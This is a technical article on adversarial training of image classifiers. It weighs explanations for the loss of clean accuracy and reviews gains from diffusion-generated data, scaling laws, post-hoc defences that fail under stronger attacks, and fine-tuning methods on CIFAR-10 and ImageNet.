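They also showed that a network can represent such a classifier, at least for the CIFAR-10 test images. When they included these images in the training data of a wide 40-layer network, it correctly classified 100.00% of the clean images and 99.99% of them under attack. Training without the test images doesn't produce such a network.

The separation argument is weakened by its reliance on a finite sample of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that uncollected images may lie closer together. In many dimensions, almost any sample also looks well separated. If we drew 50,000 examples from the constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with its 10,000 weak features, the noise alone would put the closest two examples with different labels about 4.4 apart, more than 35 times the required 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier can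 be both highly accurate and robust on new examples from the same problem.

One of Yang and colleagues' own control experiments leads to the same conclusion. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, still well above 0.062. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for these random labels too, but nobody could learn it from the training set, which contains no information about the random labels of the test images.

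The separation between classes in the datasets rules out one explanation, that the benchmarks contain many images an adversary could turn into images of another class within the budget. Whether a classifier can learn to be accurate and robust on new images still depends on how well robustness generalises from the training set.

### Too little data

Adversarially trained networks generalise poorly. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean and robust accuracy were much higher on training images than on test images.

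| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Plain adversarial training cost 0.2 points of clean accuracy on the training images and 10.3 points on the test images. Almost all of the cost was therefore a failure to generalise. (These networks trained for a fixed number of epochs, so robust overfitting probably made the gaps larger.)

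Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classifiers need more data. They gave an example in which a linear classifier needs many more training examples to be robust to ℓ∞ perturbations than to be accurate on clean inputs. A small calculation shows how this can happen. There are 10,000 features, each with mean 0.2y for label y and a standard deviation of 1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get its weights.

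With unlimited data, every weight is 0.2. A clean input then scores about 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 400, where a positive score means a correct classification, and the adversary can subtract at most 0.1 × 10,000 × 0.2 = 200. With a single training example, each weight is 0.2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. On a clean input, the noise mostly cancels and the score is still about 400, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. But the amount the adversary can subtract grows with the size of each weight, whatever its sign. The average size is now 0.81, so the adversary can subtract about 814, and robust accuracy is almost zero. Robust accuracy rises to about 29% with four training examples and 99.6% with ten.

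Kumano proved a similar result for the simplified transformers. Clean prediction needed one labelled example to come close to the lowest possible error, while robust prediction needed a number proportional to the square root of the number of features to come equally close. Nakkiran reports that Bubeck and colleagues showed that, under reasonable assumptions, robust classification needs at most polynomially more data than clean classification. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a feasible amount of data often contains enough information to identify it.

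Clean accuracy stays above 99.9% throughout this calculation, so it explains low robust accuracy but not the loss of clean accuracy. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues demonstrated that loss in a regression problem. They fitted a curve to data points and required it to fit at slightly shifted inputs as well. With few data points, this requirement made the curve overfit badly, so adversarial training predicted new clean points less accurately than ordinary training did. This loss depends on having too little data, unlike the loss in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

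If poor generalisation causes the loss in clean accuracy, methods that improve generalisation should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried one such method, dropout. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so adversarial training still lost 3.6 points, compared with 4.2 without dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered its robust accuracy. With TRADES at a weight of 6, also on CIFAR-10, dropout barely changed clean accuracy but raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%.

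*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with classifiers whose scores can't change faster than the input does. A lower bound on their robust accuracy is easy to compute, so the result doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. The paper says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

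### Classifiers that are too simple

More data can't help if the learner can't represent a robust classifier. Nakkiran constructed a problem in which simple classifiers have a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but more complex ones have none. Each feature equals the label y with a probability of 51% and −y otherwise, and an ℓ∞ adversary can change each feature by up to 0.5.

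With 22,500 features, their sum is about 450y with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. (The paper gives the average contribution of a feature as 0.01, but 0.51 − 0.49 is 0.02.) The adversary can shift the sum by 11,250, which leaves almost no robust accuracy. A classifier that uses a single feature is safe from the adversary, but its clean and robust accuracy are both only 51%. For linear classifiers that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

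$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some constant γ that doesn't depend on the number of features. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach 100%.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the trade-off. It rounds each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up, which removes any perturbation the adversary can make. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy, 99.87%. The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network similarly set small pixel values to zero.

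Rounding is easy, but in a second construction the robust classifier is exponentially more complex than one that is accurate only on clean inputs. Most of the features together determine the label, but through a function that is extremely hard to compute. One additional feature reveals the label directly, but its signal is so small that the adversary can erase it. A classifier that reads this feature is perfectly accurate on clean inputs and has no robustness, while a robust classifier has to compute the hard function. The additional feature adds no information about the label and only makes it easier to compute.

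Bubeck and colleagues proposed a related explanation, that robust classifiers can be computationally hard to find. Nakkiran summarises their example of a problem in which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn one. A larger network would not help with that problem, since it would still need an efficient training algorithm.

Morris and colleagues proved that the best robust boundary stays near the Bayes boundary if classifiers can have any shape. This is consistent with Nakkiran's view that restricted classifiers can make the trade-off much worse, but the theorem doesn't rule out some loss of clean accuracy.

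Experiments suggest that capacity matters mainly for small networks. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks failed only under adversarial training, and their wider CIFAR-10 network lost less clean accuracy than the narrower one. Yang and colleagues' wide network, however, classified nearly all its training images correctly even under attack, so it was large enough to fit them. It might still have been too small to represent a rule that also works on new images, since memorising images and recognising objects may require different kinds of complexity.

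### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about what should reduce the cost.

| Explanation | With much more data | With a larger network | Clean accuracy on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap, or only fragile features can supply some of the accuracy | The cost remains | The cost remains | No clear prediction, since a large network can memorise them |
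| There is too little data | The cost shrinks | Little change | Stays high |
| The classifiers are too simple | The cost remains | The cost shrinks | Falls |

The 99.8% accuracy on training images is evidence against the explanation that wide networks lose clean accuracy because they lack capacity. It is consistent with a lack of training data, and also with the explanation that adversarial training stops networks from using fragile features. A network that can't use these features might memorise the training images it would otherwise need them to classify, and then misclassify similar test images.

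Experiments that vary the amount of training data have so far given evidence for both explanations. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several datasets. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and it lowered clean accuracy only as the training set grew. We would expect this if ordinary training needs a fair amount of data to discover many weak, fragile features. But their largest training sets were the standard full datasets, and later work with far larger sets of synthetic images raised clean and robust accuracy together, as the data explanation predicts.

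Extra data can raise an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy without narrowing the gap to an ordinary network, which might gain just as much from the same images. A fair test therefore trains both networks on the extra data and compares their clean accuracy. If the gap kept shrinking as data was added, lack of data would be the main cause. If it levelled off above zero, and larger networks didn't reduce it either, the likely cause would be fragile features for which the images contain no robust substitute.

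In four of five medical datasets, Mouton and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones. Fragile features could explain this reversal, because blur or noise can destroy them while leaving the visible object intact. Too little data or too simple a classifier would give no particular reason to expect it. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that fragile features account for part of the loss in clean accuracy. It is not conclusive, since training on perturbed images may also teach a network to tolerate noise directly, whichever features it uses.

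## Raising both accuracies with more data and larger models

If adversarial training loses accuracy partly because it has too little data, more images should raise both clean and robust accuracy. Researchers now generate the extra images with diffusion models. Together with longer training and larger networks, these images have raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 95%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from about 55% to 72–74%. Forecasts suggest further gains of this kind will be slow and very expensive.

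### Training on generated images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later work follows.

1. Take a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and their classes.
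2. Generate images of each class, and use the requested class as the label.
3. For a set of one million, generate five million, score them with an ordinary classifier and keep the best-scoring fifth of each class. For larger sets, keep everything.
4. Fill each training batch with real and generated images in a fixed proportion. The share of real images is 30% with one million generated images and 20% with more.
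5. Train with TRADES and averaged weights.

An epoch still means 50,000 images, so it takes no longer than before. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, collected results for different numbers of generated images on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. (In WideResNet-28-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of two by two pixels.)

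| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |

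The architecture and the length of training also change, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the images. With 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, Wang and colleagues measured 67.2% on WideResNet-28-10, slightly less than with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs. Twenty million images were probably enough for a network of that size.

Generated images seem to help mainly by making memorisation harder. Without them, the network sees each training image 200 times in 200 epochs. With one million generated images and 400 epochs, it sees each one about 14 times, and with 20 million and 2,400 epochs, it sees each one about five times. Wang and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared.

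The diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs, so its images contain no new observations. Part of the apparent shortage of data was therefore a failure to learn enough from those photographs. Results on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that new observations help too. A generator trained on that dataset's own images raised clean accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% and robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. A generator trained on all of ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet is drawn, raised them to 65.2% and 31.3%.

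The importance of image quality is less clear. One million images from a newer diffusion model gave WideResNet-28-10 the same robust accuracy (63.4%) as 100 million from an older one, and 3.6 points higher clean accuracy. But the older model was not given a class for each image, so a classifier labelled the images afterwards, and these labels may have been worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality may not be the most important factor, citing earlier work that found generated images easier to classify than real ones.

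The improvement also carries over only partly to attacks the network did not train on. Between the second and fifth rows of the table, accuracy rose 7.3 points under the ℓ∞ attack but only 3.1 points under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5.

### Aligning features with a diffusion model

Diffusion models can also supply a training signal through their internal features. Huang and colleagues found that these features change less under attack than those of an ordinary classifier and are more varied than those of an adversarially trained one. On their own, the features resist only small perturbations, so the researchers use them as a target when training a separate classifier.

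For each training image x, they add a little noise, pass the result and its label through a frozen diffusion model, and record the signals h_D(x) in a middle layer. The classifier receives the perturbed image x + δ. A small extra network g converts the classifier's features h(x + δ) into the same format, and the loss rewards similarity between the two:

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\,h_D(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=1.2,$$

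where L_adv is the TRADES loss. Since the target comes from the image without the adversary's perturbation, the classifier learns to produce similar features despite the attack. After training, the diffusion model and g are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 13% longer on ImageNet.

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, starting from pretrained weights.

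| Data and network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% / 55.3% | 89.2% / 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% / 63.4% | 92.3% / 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% / 67.3% | 93.2% / 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% / 71.3% | 95.1% / 72.0% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9% / 49.4% | 74.5% / 51.8% |
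| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% / 54.3% | 76.3% / 56.4% |

On CIFAR-10, alignment adds much less once the classifier also trains on generated images, as expected when the images and the features come from the same diffusion model. On ImageNet, the gain in robust accuracy falls only from 2.4 to 2.1 points for ConvNeXt-B, but from 1.3 to about 0.7 points for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

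Two control experiments suggest that the diffusion model's training matters. When the alignment target came from the same architecture trained as a classifier on equally noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.6%, lower than the 63.4% without alignment. With features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three widely used pretrained image models, training collapsed within a few epochs.

### A scaling law for robustness

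Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Almost every image appeared only once in training. The images came from seven generators with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures a generator's quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero for a perfect match.

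They then fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images. In one, the loss depends on the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the FID, written F:

$$L(N,D,F)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E(1+F)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here ε is a fitted exponent, not the perturbation budget. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and unlimited images of that quality. The constants were fitted on four of the generators, and the formula also predicted the losses for two others.

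The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute. Training takes about C = 7822·N·D arithmetic operations, compared with 6·N·D for an ordinary language model. The number is so large because ten-step PGD training with TRADES takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image, and a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions, about 145 on average by this count. Minimising the loss for a fixed C gives

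$$N^*\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^*\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

with fitted exponents of 0.48 and 0.52. With ten times the compute, the best choice is therefore a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images.

By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, and used more than 10²¹ operations. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack, and it still ranks first on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of the 79-million-weight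 network, but training it took roughly five times the compute or more.

The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited images from a perfect generator. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also about 90%. Reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024.

These numbers depend on extrapolating the curve to four billion times the compute of the largest run used for the fit, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The plateau also depends on the assumption that the third term exists and stays constant, and it describes WideResNets trained in one way. The compute split derived from the formula has better support, because Bartoldson and colleagues tested it with new training runs.

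### Other evidence on the forecast

Debenedetti and colleagues also found slow growth. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses, activation functions and numbers of attack steps, took the best result at each level of compute, and fitted

$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=50.86\times C^{0.01},$$

with C in their own units of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%.

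Their curve can't be used for long-range forecasts. It has no ceiling, so it eventually passes 100%. The exponent is also rounded to 0.01, so the unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015. Going from 60% to 90% would take about 10¹⁸ times the compute with an exponent of 0.01, but about 10³⁵ times with 0.005 and 10¹² times with 0.015. These networks also had at most one million generated images. Much of the extra compute went into larger networks and stronger attacks on the same data, so the slow growth may partly reflect a lack of data. With generated images, the choice of loss mattered less and the size of the network mattered more.

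The 2026 results of Huang and colleagues indirectly test whether a different architecture escapes the trend. With 20 million generated images and feature alignment, their ViT-B/2 reached 67.7% robust accuracy after 500 epochs, while WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.9% after 2,400. By a rough count, each run used about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so two very different architectures got almost the same robustness from about the same compute. A longer ViT-B/2 run used about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations and reached 72.0%, slightly more than the 71.6% that Bartoldson and colleagues got from about 2.1 × 10²⁰. This reduction in compute is useful but tiny compared with the factor of a billion in the forecast. None of these results is close enough to 90% to test the plateau.

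### Perturbed images that no longer fit their label

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked images, marking their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

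The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure, which happens to match the predicted plateau.

A stricter count gives a lower figure. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers, including GPT-4, got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the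 estimate for people to 96.5%.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people also mislabelled some of the clean ones. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Depending on whether that means percentage points or a relative difference, errors on clean images account for three to four of the 9.5 points that people lost. The sample is also very small, and the participants knew the research. Still, it is hard to attribute the errors on the deceptive images to carelessness.

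They also weaken the argument from separated classes. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than twice the usual budget apart, and concluded that full accuracy and full robustness are compatible. But a perturbation within the budget can sometimes make a photograph look to people like another class, even though no such image is in the dataset. A classifier that always agreed with people would then lose robust accuracy, because the test still uses the original label.

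Attacks on robust networks are more likely to have this effect than attacks on ordinary ones, according to earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite. The share of invalid images may therefore change as networks improve, even with the budget fixed at 8/255. The researchers suggest removing invalid images from the test and designing attacks that preserve the label. Their preliminary results indicate that the attacks used in training also produce some invalid images, which would teach the network wrong labels.

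### Changing a network after training

Some methods are meant to improve a robust network without retraining it. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network's layers that replaces a feature with its average value whenever the two are close. The idea is that small deviations from the average contribute little to accuracy but can be exploited by an adversary. Adding MeanSparse to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues appeared to raise AutoAttack accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, with 93.6% clean accuracy.

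That gain disappeared under a better attack. The new operation is flat around the average, so the gradient there is zero and the attack loses information. When evaluators used a smooth approximation of the operation to calculate the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 73.1%, according to RobustBench. Accuracy also fell for other networks.

| Test and original network | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, better attack |
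|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

In all three cases, the network was less robust with the addition than without it. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at the uncorrected 75.3%.

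Other additions have also proved less robust than first reported. RobustBench lists a network whose final block solves a differential equation. Its accuracy fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% when evaluators added perturbations made for the network it was based on. Huang and colleagues retested a classifier built on randomly noised diffusion features. When they averaged over the noise, its accuracy fell from the reported 46.0% to 17.3%. Retesting has changed the results of plain adversarially trained networks much less. A newer attack lowered the best CIFAR-100 result on RobustBench by only 0.01 percentage points, to 42.66%.

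### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the predictions of two finished networks. If p_s holds the class probabilities from an ordinary network and p_r those from a robust one, the mixture is

$$p=(1-\alpha)\,p_s+\alpha\,p_r .$$

Suppose α is 0.6 and an attack makes the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class. The ordinary network then adds 0.4 to that class's probability in the mixture, so the mixture stays correct only if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. On clean images, the ordinary network's output should determine the prediction whenever the robust network has low confidence. The mixture therefore works well if the robust network is highly confident when it is right, even under attack, and less confident when it is wrong.

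Adversarially trained networks often have too little confidence for this. *MixedNUTS* therefore applies a nonlinear function to the robust network's scores before mixing them. A grid search chooses the function and α, so no weights need training. The function hardly changes the robust network's own accuracy.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.2% | 69.7% |
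| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 81.5% | 58.5% |

The CIFAR figures come from an attack adapted to the mixture and are only slightly below the AutoAttack results. The benefit is largest on CIFAR-100, where the best single robust network on RobustBench has 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy. The mixture's clean accuracy is almost eight points higher, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. On CIFAR-10, a single network, the ViT-B/2 with feature alignment, has since reached almost the same clean accuracy as the mixture, with robust accuracy 2.3 points higher.

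The mixture has drawbacks not shown in the table. Both networks have to run on every image, and the two used for CIFAR-10 have about 500 million weights in total. The ordinary networks were also pretrained on large outside datasets, so some of the clean accuracy comes from extra data.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Adversarial training can also start from pretrained weights. Huang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from random weights and reached 70.7% clean accuracy and 48.1% under AutoAttack. Starting from DINOv3 weights, they reached 74.7% and 54.9%. Training collapsed when DINOv3's features were the alignment target, but the model's weights worked well as initial values, which adversarial training can change.

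Fine-tuning all the weights takes a lot of memory. LoRA, a common way to reduce this, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, instead train a subset of the original weights. They run one epoch of adversarial training, add up the size of each weight's gradients, and train only the 5% of weights in the main layers with the largest totals. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size.

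They pretrained this transformer on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

| Method | Weights trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Peak memory | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.6 GiB | 4.9 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.1 GiB | 7.1 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.6 GiB | 4.8 |

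The choice of weights matters. Training only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients on clean images gave 54.3% clean accuracy and 25.4% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for the sparse method. But the sparse method saves only about 15% of the memory and no time, because each step still computes every gradient. On two other transformers, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.1 and 2.7 points lower than that of full fine-tuning.

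All these results are also far below those of networks trained on generated images. Even without such images, the WideResNet-34-10 in the first table reached 55.3%. A short fine-tuning run is therefore a poor way to get robustness on CIFAR-10, whichever weights it changes.

### Choosing for a given compute budget

A small network trained from scratch is the better choice on CIFAR-10 for someone with one graphics card and a few hours. In Pan and Yao's comparison, an 18-layer network reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack after about two hours of PGD training with averaged weights, and the single-step method LIET came close in less than half that time. A longer run can add one million generated images that Wang, Pang and colleagues have released, which avoids running a diffusion model. RobustBench lists 18-layer networks trained with that many generated images at about 57%.

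Generated images and feature alignment are both worth using on a budget of tens or hundreds of GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR at around two minutes per epoch on four H100 cards. At that speed, training WideResNet-28-10 with one million images for 400 epochs takes about 53 GPU-hours and reaches 92.3% clean accuracy and 64.1% robust accuracy. Using 20 million images and 2,400 epochs takes about 320 GPU-hours and raises clean accuracy by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 3.8 points. For ImageNet, fine-tuning a pretrained network for 100 epochs takes about 130 GPU-hours, and starting from random weights would waste much of the budget.

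The scaling law becomes useful when thousands of GPU-hours are available. Following it means increasing the network size and the number of distinct images at about the same rate, and using the best generator available. At the speed of the WideResNet-28-10 runs, the 10²¹ operations behind the 73.7% result would take roughly 10,000 GPU-hours. If the network will classify many images after training, a smaller one may use less compute overall. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute.
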